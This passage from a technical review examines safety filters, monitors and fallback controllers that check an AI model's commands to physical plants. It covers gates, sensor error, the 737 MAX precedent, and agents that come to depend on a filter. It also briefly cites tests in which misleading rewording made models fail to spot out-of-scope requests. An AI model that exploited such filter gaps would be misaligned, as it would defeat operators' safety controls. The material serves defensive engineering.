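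*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites ShieldAgent, a system that extracts rules from policy documents and achieved 90.1% rule recall on web tasks. If a danger falls under just one rule, a system with that recall would miss it about one time in ten. The paper also cites a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when testers altered the requests to mislead the models.

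A separate model that only looks for danger might do better. In Sun and Zhang's tests, the model that should have noticed the empty pot was also carrying out the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often recognised a harm when asked about it directly, even though they caused it while working. Neither study tested whether a separate model would catch these dangers.

Such a judge would be safest if it could refuse a command or refer it to a person, but never permit something the fixed rules forbid. Its mistakes could then cause delays but could not enlarge the set of allowed actions. Wang, Qi and colleagues suggest adding a language model to their system in a similar role, to flag hazards that numerical limits miss.

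### False refusals and forbidden work

The most favourable figure for strict rules comes from Wang, Qi and colleagues, whose filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. Penkov and colleagues cite this figure in their sputtering paper. The filter runs each script in a simulation, lists the hardware operations the script would perform, and compares them with fixed limits. It does not use a language model to decide whether to approve a script.

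The researchers ran these tests on live control hardware at the University of Maryland, but without signals from trapped ions. Penkov and colleagues describe the campaign as 1,932 attack scripts plus the control set. In the original paper, however, the 1,932 appear to include the 631 legitimate scripts, which would mean there were fewer attacks.

The filter refused none of these scripts, which is a good result, but they did the kind of work it was built to accept. They ran calibrations in which every operation is fixed before the experiment measures anything. By design, the filter does not automatically approve programs whose later operations depend on a measurement. The simulation always returns a photon count of zero, so it follows only one branch of such a program, and a program with 20 yes-or-no measurements could have more than a million branches.

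The filter therefore does not automatically approve an experiment that resets an ion based on the detector's latest measurement, even though such an experiment is useful and legitimate. This does not count as a false refusal because the sample contained no such scripts. Wang, Qi and colleagues report that the restriction did not affect the calibrations they needed. They also withheld some equipment from the agent completely. The filter refuses any script that operates the valve admitting oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

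Their paper is inconsistent about unlisted equipment. One passage states that the filter blocks a script that uses an unlisted device and refers it to a person, but a later table states that such devices are out of scope and pass. A plant's owner would need to know which is true, because the default applies to everything the rule-writer forgot. Blocking by default is safer but causes more false refusals. Wang, Qi and colleagues accept this tradeoff in their plan to replace a list of forbidden programming constructs with a list of permitted ones.

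Even a low rate of false refusals adds up in a plant. Bhattarai and Vu's target was under 5%. If a system issues a command every five minutes, a 5% rate would mean about 14 false refusals a day, and staff might start looking for ways around the gate.

A site can avoid some refusals by relying on the operator to apply a written rule instead of enforcing it in software. Penkov and colleagues did this with limits on how fast the power may rise, how thick a film may be and how long a run may last, although software could easily check all three.

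### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. In their example, a carer tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if residents need it, and leave them undisturbed during rest periods.

- **Before any observation**, a first layer compares the plan with the instructions and site policy. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
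- **After sensing but before movement**, a second layer decides whether conditions allow the plan. It finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure and removes that visit.
- **During movement**, a third layer stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water.

The basic point is sound, since nobody can confirm hours in advance that a corridor will be empty. The stronger claim, that a safe design needs at least three independently certified layers, is less convincing. According to the proof, a design with fewer layers either fails a requirement or contains three layers with hidden boundaries. Even a single component that does all the checks in sequence counts as three layers, so a counterexample is almost impossible.

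The proof also requires the policy check to finish before the system observes the world. Bensalem and colleagues justify this order on the grounds that physical actions are hard to undo, but that is only a reason to finish the check before anything moves. The tank's gate can check in one step whether the model may set the inflow and whether the level allows the requested value. An interlock can then protect the tank while the water flows.

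*PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, has five safety mechanisms. Four check that the components are compatible, that each planned action translates into a valid command, that the command is safe to issue, and that the components are still communicating. The last is the robot's own limits on force, speed and workspace. This is consistent with Bensalem and colleagues, who allow for more than three layers. But each mechanism handles a particular kind of failure, and designers may find it more practical to plan around those failures than to aim for three layers.

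Their illustrative calculation contains an error that matters for certification. The three layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the system is safe only if all three work. Whatever the overlap between their failures, the probability of safety is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

The paper then adds 0.02 for each of the three pairs of layers that can fail together, and presents the result, 0.83, as a better minimum. But the exact probability from the same figures is 0.826. The formula gives a maximum, because it counts a run as safe when all three layers fail. A plant owner who relied on it would overstate the plant's safety.

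The calculation also assumes that each layer guards against a different danger, so a failure in any one makes the system unsafe. With backup protections, such as the tank's gate and its interlock, harm occurs only if all of them fail. A plant needs checks for each kind of danger and backups for the worst ones. In either case, someone still has to write the rules inside each layer, and Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem.

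### Evidence that the rules are complete enough

No test can prove that a list contains every danger, but a structured search can make gaps less likely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies one such method to the control of AI systems. Analysts ask four questions about each command, and the table applies them to running the tank's pump.

| Question | Possible danger | Possible response |
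|---|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The town runs short of water | Start the pump automatically when pressure is low |
| What if it comes in the wrong conditions? | The outlet valve is closed | Forbid the combination |
| What if it comes too early or too late? | The pump starts before the valve has finished opening | Allow 30 seconds at most |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The tank empties and the pump runs dry | Stop the pump at a minimum depth |

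As the first row shows, a gate that only accepts or refuses commands cannot supply a command that the model fails to give. Asking the last question might have exposed a gap in the sputtering machine's configuration, which did not define a safe state for a pause. As a result, when a fault paused a recipe, the pause did not close any valves or stop any gas.

Software can then check whether any permitted sequence of commands leads to a listed danger in the plant model. Engineers can also run the plant's past commands through the rules to find safe commands they would block, and replay accidents from similar plants to find gaps in the rules. People who did not write the rules should design some of the tests, because test cases drawn from the rules mostly confirm what the rules already cover.

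Operating experience helps with common dangers but much less with rare ones. If a plant runs for 3,000 hours without revealing a new danger, its owner can be about 95% confident that new dangers appear less than once in 1,000 hours, provided conditions stay the same. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years. Owners of identical plants can pool their records, but they still have to rely mainly on hazard analysis and independent interlocks for the worst accidents.

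Engineers can gather this evidence for a water tank or a cooling system, where the equipment is known and changes slowly. A home robot may face a different arrangement of pots, cookers and cables every day, so its written rules will probably remain incomplete, and training can contribute much more there.

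## Does the command layer know the true state of the plant?

Even a complete set of rules fails if the command layer applies it to the wrong state. The barrier filter for the water tank caps the inflow at 0.1 + 0.5 × (2.0 − depth). The proof that the tank never overflows assumes that this is the true depth, but the filter has only a sensor reading.

Suppose the level sensor reads 0.3 metres low, so it shows 1.5 metres when the water is 1.8 metres deep. The model's output stays at an inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The filter limits this to 0.35, although the correct cap is 0.2. It lowers the cap as the water rises, but the cap is always 0.15 too high, and the water reaches the rim after 61 seconds. The sensor then reads 1.7 metres, so the filter's log shows 0.3 metres of free space as the tank starts to spill.

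Adding 0.3 metres to every reading prevents the spill. But when the sensor is accurate, filling stops at 1.7 metres, leaving the top 15% of the tank unused. If the sensor can also read 0.3 metres high, filling may stop at 1.4 metres.

### Checking every state the plant could be in

This margin is a simple case of a more general check, which Or sets out in the notation used earlier. Let *U* be the uncertainty set, meaning every state the plant could be in, given the errors and age of the sensor readings. The command layer passes an action *a* only if

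max<sub>s∈U</sub> max<sub>k</sub> *c*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0,

where *k* numbers the constraints. In words, the action has to satisfy every constraint in every possible state. With a reading of 1.5 and an error of up to 0.3 metres either way, *U* runs from 1.2 to 1.8 metres. The greatest depth is always the worst case for overflow, so the check gives the same answer as the margin.

An obstacle is harder to handle because the worst state depends on the command. If a robot is heading for a post and its position is uncertain by 20 centimetres to either side, it should pass on whichever side of the post's centre it is already on. Either turn is wrong for some of the robot's possible positions, so a filter that requires one command to work for all of them may stop the robot or slow it severely.

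*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares filters that check the whole set of possible states with filters that check only the estimate and add a margin. Each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated drone flights past an obstacle. At a fairly large position error, drones collided in 17.7% of flights with an ordinary barrier filter and in 3.8% to 15.7% with three versions that added a margin. With a whole-set filter, no drones collided, but 2% of flights ran out of time, and each calculation took 45 milliseconds instead of about half a millisecond.

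Their own filter is a compromise that assumes the worst case for how the drone's safety margin would change without any new command, but uses the best estimate of the command's effect. The drone had no collisions in this test with either this filter or a neural network trained to imitate it. The network was about as fast as the ordinary filter, but it lacks a formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues then tried the network on a robot dog that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The dog hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the new one. Ten runs are too few to establish the difference on their own, but the new filter also did better in simulations. The researchers had also set the filter's error bound to cover errors they already knew about, which is much easier than finding a bound for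 a machine in service.

Work on this problem goes back at least to *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) tested a filter of this kind on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. These filters need a known bound on the estimation error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) showed how to build a filter without that bound. The filter keeps the plant in the original safe set when errors are small and in an enlarged set when they are bigger.

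On the tank, their method amounts to lowering the cap by a constant. Lowering it by 0.15 has the same effect as the margin of 0.3 metres. If the sensor then reads 0.4 metres low, the enlarged set extends to a depth of 2.1 metres, which is 10 centimetres above the rim. So the engineer can build the filter without knowing the largest sensor error, but still needs that number to find out whether the guarantee rules out an overflow.

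### AEGIS and its remaining collisions

For a robot that works from camera images, estimating the state is most of the problem. AEGIS, the filter from *VLSA*, does it in stages:

1. A vision-language model reads the robot's instruction and a camera image, and names the one object that most threatens to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints give a cloud of points on its surface. Software discards the farthest 20% as likely errors and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
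4. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around those points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper.
5. A barrier filter keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

The paper proves that the gripper will never touch the obstacle. The proof assumes that AEGIS has identified the right object, that the points are accurate and complete, that each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents, and that the gripper and obstacle start apart. The third step can break these assumptions. If the discarded fifth of the points includes the neck of a bottle, the neck sticks out of the ellipsoid and the proof no longer covers it. The proof also doesn't cover the robot's elbow or any second obstacle.

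The tests covered 16 simulated tasks with two obstacle placements each and 50 episodes per placement, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The gripper could move but not turn in one version and had its full range of motion in the other.

| | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Movement without turning | 18.7% before, 77.9% with AEGIS | 50.9% before, 68.1% with AEGIS |
| Full motion | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
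| Full motion, long tasks only | 16.5%, 59.8% | 54.3%, 46.3% |

Besides helping the robot avoid collisions, AEGIS usually helped it finish its work, because without the filter the robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the object it was looking for. On long tasks with full motion, however, completion fell by eight percentage points. The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle, but that figure can't include the much slower vision-language model. The paper also describes running AEGIS on a real robot arm but gives no success rates for it.

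Collisions still happened in 22% of episodes without turning and 31% with full motion. *VLSA* attributes them mainly to perception errors, in which AEGIS chose the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or discarded too many of its points. It also reports that parts of the arm that the filter doesn't constrain sometimes hit things.

Later work suggests that the unprotected parts of the robot matter more than this account implies. The gripper-only method from English and colleagues had exact obstacle positions, but collisions still occurred in 17% of episodes. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simplified stand-in for AEGIS and gave it the obstacle's true outline. Collisions still occurred in an average of 21% of episodes across their tests with stationary obstacles.

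*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that also depends on cameras but models every moving part of the arm, all the objects that the task doesn't require the robot to touch, and whatever the gripper is holding. On the same benchmark, 97.38% of its episodes were free of collisions. The systems use different barriers and count collisions differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Even so, a camera-based filter would be unlikely to do this well if poor perception were the main cause of the earlier collisions.

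It is easy to leave a held object out of the body that a filter protects. *VLPSA* (2026), which describes another full-body filter, notes that gripper-only filters struggle when an obstacle lies in the robot's path, because the limits have to protect the object during the whole journey. Zhen and colleagues' proof has a gap at the moment of grasping, when the object becomes part of the protected body and may already be too close to something else. Their robot completed its task without a collision in only 59.38% of episodes.

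### When the check relies on the model

AEGIS uses a vision-language model that is too slow to run at every step. An estimate made only at the start goes out of date as soon as something moves. Park and colleagues' filter, KNOWS, avoids this problem by taking some of its information from the robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model.

A separate vision network finds every movable object at the start and tracks its position at each step. The filter must then identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, since treating a mug as an obstacle would stop the robot from picking it up. It does this using the VLA model's attention, the internal weights that govern how strongly each part of the image influences the next movement. One small part of the model, identified in four trial episodes, reliably gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to handle. KNOWS exempts that object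 and treats all the others as obstacles. If no object clearly gets the most weight, it treats them all as obstacles.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds, which just fits within the robot's 50-millisecond cycle. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| | No filter | True outline, located once | KNOWS |
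|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The moving obstacles stopped after only 1.5 seconds, but the filter with the fixed estimate kept avoiding the places where they had been and did barely better than no filter. KNOWS had somewhat more collisions than the fixed-estimate filter when the obstacles didn't move, which seems acceptable because it worked in both cases.

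The loss of independence is harder to measure. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a mug, and the VLA model mistakes a glass vase for it. The robot reaches for the vase, the model's attention falls on it, and KNOWS removes it from its list of obstacles. The model's mistake therefore removes the protection for the object it endangers. A separate vision-language model might also mistake the vase for a mug, but the VLA model's error wouldn't be the cause.

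Park and colleagues recorded how strongly the model attended to the correct object early in 80 long episodes. When a successful and a failed episode are compared at random, attention was stronger in the successful one 89% of the time. The signal that KNOWS depends on therefore tends to be weaker in episodes where the robot later fails. Weak attention could, however, serve as an early warning and prompt the robot to stop. The rule of exempting nothing without a clear lead also helps when the model's attention is split between objects, but not when it is firmly on the wrong one.

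If a model misjudges a scene once in 100 times and an independent check misses the danger once in 100 times, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If the check fails whenever the model does, they fail together once in 100 times, and the check adds no protection. Running the check in separate software doesn't make it independent if both programs use the same dirty camera. The model and the filter on the tank would have the same blind spot if both took the depth from the same sensor.

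### Silent failure and the Boeing 737 MAX

Any of these errors can occur without triggering an alarm. The result is what Or calls a silent failure, in which the command layer authorises an action that is unacceptable in the plant's true state, or does so on evidence too poor to justify it, or both.

The second condition also covers commands that are harmless only by luck. If the tank's sensor has died and the software is reusing an old reading of 1.0 metres, passing an inflow of 0.5 is a silent failure even if the water happens still to be at 1.0 metres and no harm results. This condition is the more useful part of the definition in operation. Nobody can observe the true state directly, but software can check the age and quality of its evidence before it passes a command.

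The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a well-documented precedent, although no AI was involved. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS so that the control column would feel as heavy as regulations require when the aircraft flies at a steep angle to the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured that angle, but the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that erroneous data from only one of them had activated MCAS.

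In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a recently fitted sensor was 21 degrees out of alignment because of an error in an earlier repair. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how one invalid sensor input triggered four successive nose-down commands.

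The aircraft's computers checked the sensors' wiring, but a bent or miscalibrated sensor passes that check because its circuit still works. The FAA calls the output of such a sensor "valid erroneous" data. A message to warn the pilots that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a limited amount, but if the pilot corrected the trim and released the switch, another command followed five seconds later. Together, these commands moved the stabiliser so far that the pilots could no longer counter it with the control column alone.

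Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. The Lion Air error was nearly four times that threshold. The redesign also allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep, and it limits the total movement so that the pilots can always keep control with the column. These limits reduce the harm from a false reading that the comparison misses. For example, if the wiring check detects that one sensor has failed, MCAS uses only the other. The FAA accepts this because a second failure in the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause only one command, of at most 2.5 degrees.

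The pilots were a backup, but they succeeded only some of the time. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA still required a redesign so that safety wouldn't depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the investigators blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier as well as the design.

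One part of the remedy, shutting MCAS off when its sensors disagree, doesn't carry over to a command layer. MCAS can shut off because a pilot is flying the aircraft. If a safety filter shut off, the AI model would control the plant unchecked. The filter has to block the model's commands instead and hand control to a fallback that doesn't need the doubtful reading.

### Choosing a remedy

A margin suits small, ordinary errors because it always reduces the plant's usable operating range. Allowing for a one-metre error in a tank's level sensor, for example, could leave half the tank unused, so large errors have to be detected instead.

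Health checks can catch some sensor faults. With an inflow of 0.35 and an outflow of 0.1, the water should rise by about six centimetres in 15 seconds, so software can quickly detect a stuck gauge. A gauge that always reads 0.3 metres low would pass, because its reading would still rise by the right amount. Like the wiring check on the 737 MAX, this test finds broken instruments much more easily than inaccurate ones.

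A second level sensor would catch the constant error. To prevent overflow, the filter can use the higher reading without identifying which sensor is wrong. That doesn't work when high and low values are both dangerous, as in a reactor that must be neither too hot nor too cold. Three sensors are better there, because if only one is faulty, the middle reading always lies within the range of the two good ones.

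The command layer needs only a time stamp on each reading to refuse to act on old ones. Suppose the readings stop at 1.5 metres while the inflow is 0.2. If the outlet is also blocked, the water could reach the rim in two and a half minutes, so the layer has to close the inlet before then as well as refuse new commands. The layer can also widen the margin as the reading ages, just as Rober and colleagues' error bound grew while their robot dog's position drifted.

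For a spill that could kill someone, the best protection is an interlock with its own sensor, because it doesn't use the command layer's state estimate. But independent equipment also needs independent testing, as the failed switch at Buncefield showed. Before the 737 MAX could fly again, airlines had to hold each aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors at known angles and verify the readings, and the repair manual gained a final independent check. Without such tests, if a workshop misaligned two sensors by the same 21 degrees, their readings would agree and the 5.5-degree comparison would miss the error.

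## What happens when the command layer overrides the model?

Even with an accurate state estimate, a command layer can respond badly to a dangerous proposal. Suppose a language model is steering a car at 10 metres a second, and an obstacle is 26 metres ahead. If the command layer refuses the model's next steering command and sends nothing in its place, the car continues straight and hits the obstacle in 2.6 seconds. A refusal leaves the previous command in force, so it needs the same safety check as any other action.

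Stopping the equipment is not always safe. A lorry may hit a car that brakes hard in front of it, and a reactor heats up if its cooling pump stops.

### Four responses to a bad proposal

A command layer can override the model by rejecting its proposal, correcting it, handing control to a fallback controller or requesting another proposal, but each of these is the wrong choice in some situations.

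| Response | What reaches the plant | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The previous command stays in force | The car needs a new steering command to miss the obstacle |
| Correction | The nearest command within the limits | A model adds 4 litres a minute each of acid and alkali to a vessel. The filter cuts the alkali to 3 because of a limit on that pump, so a litre of acid a minute stays unneutralised |
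| Handover | Commands from the fallback controller | A satellite goes into safe mode and stays intact, but loses its mission |
| New proposal | Nothing new until a proposal passes | The car hits the obstacle while the language model is still producing its next answer |

The satellite example comes from University of Florida slides on spacecraft autonomy, which list space weather as one cause of such a shutdown. Losing the mission is better than losing the satellite, so handover is wrong only if a milder response would have been safe. The acid example has a simpler remedy, which is to have the filter limit the ratio of the two flows as well as each pump.

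Refusing a command works well when the plant can safely stay as it is. Joo and Kim's run that ended after five refusals did no harm because the chamber's existing setpoint was safe. Asking the model for a new proposal also works well when the plant is slow and a safe setting stays in place in the meantime, as in the simulate-and-check loops described earlier.

### What a fallback controller has to achieve

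*Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a 2026 review, sets two conditions for a fallback. From any state in which the fallback may take over, it must bring the plant to a set of final states within a fixed time, keeping the plant in the safe set on the way. It must then be able to keep the plant in those final states. A car that stops in a motorway lane may meet the first condition but not the second, because traffic makes the lane an unsafe place to stay.

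The command layer also has to hand over early enough. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, calculate a tube of states around the path that a trusted recovery controller would follow. If the handover happens at time *τ*, anywhere inside the tube, then

*d*(*t*) ≤ *e*<sup>−*γ*(*t*−*τ*)</sup> *d*(*τ*),

where *d* is a weighted distance from the recovery path and *γ* is the rate of return. With *γ* = 0.5 per second, the distance shrinks by at least 78% in three seconds.

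As in a Simplex design, the AI's controller doesn't have to be proven safe, and it runs unmodified until the handover. The software predicts the motion under both controllers and schedules the handover before the plant can leave the tube. Berrueta and colleagues prefer this to a filter that blends two commands, because a blended path follows neither the intended plan nor a tested recovery. On a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, their system repeatedly recovered from an aggressive racing line at the limit of the tyres' grip.

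That test is impressive evidence that the method works on a fast machine. The proof still requires safe states throughout the tube and a good enough model of how the recovery controller behaves there. But engineers only have to model that one familiar controller, which is much less work than modeling everything a neural network might try.

### Recovery instead of refusal

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor and a fallback together as parts of ReGuard, a language model with a billion parameters that reads a text description of the scene. In simulation, ReGuard learned to estimate how close a car would come to an obstacle or the road's edge if it drove as safely as possible from then on. When another language model proposes an action, ReGuard lets it through if it estimates that the car could still stay safe afterward, and otherwise substitutes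 its own action.

The simulated car moves at a constant speed, and at each step the model can steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first tested each fallback by letting it drive the whole way.

| Fallback | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
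| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task and are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a version that had exact positions, so most of the information needed for recovery was in the text.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three other language models as they drove, and it gave the highest success rate with all three. A guardrail that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation just before each crash, which a real car can't do. With that guardrail, the car reached its goal no more often than with none.

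Adding a good fallback to the stop-only guardrail hardly helped. Its monitor had learned to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often handed control to the fallback too late to avoid one. Designers therefore have to build a monitor around what its fallback can do. ReGuard's own monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its fallback would fail to recover.

In the shopping test, a language model had to bring a cart below a $50 budget by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected Llama model removed some of the cheaper items first and ended at $118.98, with no removals left. ReGuard accounted for later removals and ended at $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight carts, while the smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to rank the models precisely. Blocking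 the payment would also have protected the shopper's money, so recovery matters less here than in the car.

In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, so more than half the trips still failed. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in this test and only had to phrase the advice. A fallback that relies on persuading an operator is weaker than one that can move the controls.

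Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, and that ReGuard learns one fixed definition of failure.

### States the model never met in training

An override changes the model's next input. Suppose a robot learned from demonstrations to pick up a cup, and the gripper in them always approached from above. A filter then pushes the arm sideways to avoid a bottle. The next camera image shows the cup from an angle absent from the demonstrations, and the model's next movement may be worse than usual. That movement may need another correction, which takes the arm even further from the positions in the demonstrations. This may be one reason AEGIS reduced the share of long tasks that robots completed with full motion.

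The model can also misjudge the state of the plant if it has no record of the override. Suppose the water in the tank is 1.8 metres deep, and the model proposes an inflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute, but the filter cuts it to 0.2. If the model estimates the level from its own commands, its estimate after a minute is 2.2 metres, but the true depth is 1.9. The command layer should therefore return the value it actually sent. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) gives its model a simpler signal, a flag that shows whether the safety layer overrode the last command.

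A third problem is chattering, in which the controller repeatedly drives the system toward a limit and the filter repeatedly drives it back, much as the X-62 bobbed near its altitude limits. Training the model with the filter on could reduce all of these problems, because the training data would then include the filter's corrections and their consequences.

### Does the model come to depend on the filter?

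The main worry about this kind of training is that the model may never learn to avoid danger, because the filter always does it. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training 880 agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. It compared two learning algorithms, several ways of using the filter in training, and four types of filter, with ten random starting points for each combination.

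Each filter either switched to a fallback controller or made the smallest safe change to the agent's command, and used either a precomputed safe set or a simulation of the fallback. After training, the researchers tested the agents with and without the filter. The table covers agents trained with fallback-switching filters and PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current behaviour.

| Docking task and filter | Penalty for each intervention | Success with filter | Success without filter |
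|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated fallback | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulated fallback | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated fallback | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, precomputed safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, precomputed safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter. This is partly a matter of chance, because agents with the same settings but different random starting points can turn out differently. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely.

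Success rates can hide some of the agents' dependence on the filter. The agents in the fourth row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke a speed limit in about 155 of 230 steps on average. With a penalty for interventions, such agents broke one in only about 1 of 703 steps. A plant owner who tested only whether the agents completed the task would miss this difference.

PPO gained more from the filter than SAC, the other algorithm, which reuses older experience and favours untried actions. Filters that used a precomputed safe set and switched to a fallback gave the most consistent results. But the best method overall was to train without a filter and penalise violations directly. Hamilton and colleagues judged the methods by how well agents performed with the filter off. That test is unfair to training with a filter if the plant will always have one.

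#### A drone that keeps its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, instead assumed that the filter would stay on. Their simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and angle. A predictive filter corrected its commands during training, and each training run began in a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The agent's reward at each step was

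*r* − *α*‖*u*<sub>proposed</sub> − *u*<sub>sent</sub>‖²,

where *r* measures how closely the drone follows its path, and *α* sets the penalty for proposals that need correcting. The table shows the total reward without the penalty, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | With filter | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
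| Filter, *α* = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, *α* = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, *α* = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, *α* = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The first row shows the mismatch between a model and a filter it was not trained with, which lowers the reward by about a tenth. Training with the filter on removes most of the mismatch, but at low penalties the drone becomes almost useless without the filter. At *α* = 10, the drone performs equally well with or without the filter, and its reward is less than 2% below the best filtered result. That seems a good trade-off for a plant whose filter might fail. However, all the agents broke some limits when the filter was off, so a high reward without the filter does not mean the drone is safe without it.

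Training with the filter also cut the share of training steps with a violation from 82.8% to 0.22%, which matters if training takes place on real equipment. It made the drone's motion less jerky, although each training step took about five times as long.

On a real drone, the best filtered training improved the reward by 20% over plain training but by only 1.4% over training with a penalty for violations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from teaching the model to stay away from limits, whether through filtering or penalties.

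### FAITH

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the task model and the filter at the same time but give them separate goals. The method does not need a formula for the plant's motion. A safety critic like ShieldVLA's learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the least possible peak harm after taking action *a* in state *s*. A value of zero or below means that a safe future exists. The filter is another network, which learns to minimise

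‖*a*<sub>sent</sub> − *a*<sub>proposed</sub>‖² + *λ* max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>sent</sub>) + *δ*),

where *δ* is a safety margin and *λ* is a large weight. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises danger. The task model learns only from the task reward, but it earns that reward for the actions the filter sends. With a perfect filter, the best model trained this way would do as well as the best possible safe controller.

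On a standard benchmark with a simulated car, FAITH earned an average reward of 19.20 with no violations. When the filter was added only after the task model had trained, the reward fell to 8.96 and 98.44% of runs were safe. A new task model trained with FAITH's finished filter in place scored 18.46, also with no violations. A plant owner could therefore build and test the filter first, then train the AI with it in place.

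The researchers also tested a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of protected areas as it walked. With the filter, it did so in 99.95% of 4,096 walks, compared with 80.37% without one, and kept 97% of the unfiltered reward. At one setting, a simpler barrier filter that the task model had not trained with kept the same share of the reward, with 99.71% of walks safe. The difference in safety is about ten walks in 4,096, so the humanoid result is weaker evidence for training through the filter than the car result.

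#### When no safe action exists

A strong push can put the robot in a state from which it cannot avoid the protected area. An ordinary barrier filter then cannot return a command, because none meets its limits. FAITH's formula still gives a command, and a large *λ* keeps that command close to the least harmful one. If commands range from −1 to 1 and *λ* is 100, a filter that minimises the formula exactly keeps predicted harm within 0.04 of the lowest possible value.

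In simulation, the robot responded to hard pushes by sacrificing its balance and falling away from the protected area. It stayed out of the area in 85.45% of these trials, slightly more than the 84.52% achieved with the best barrier filter, but its task reward was much lower. A real robot also fell this way in a demonstration with boxes in place of a person, but no safety statistics were collected.

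Zhang and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained filter, which is also sensitive to its settings. In a simple test with an object moving along a line, FAITH was safe in every run that began in a recoverable state. With *λ* at a quarter of its usual maximum, almost every such run broke the limit.

*SAFTER* (2026) takes a similar approach with a known model of the robot's motion. Its filter tests 2,400 distances to obstacles along the predicted path to check whether a backup controller could still recover. The task model trains through this check.

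### Time limits for recovery

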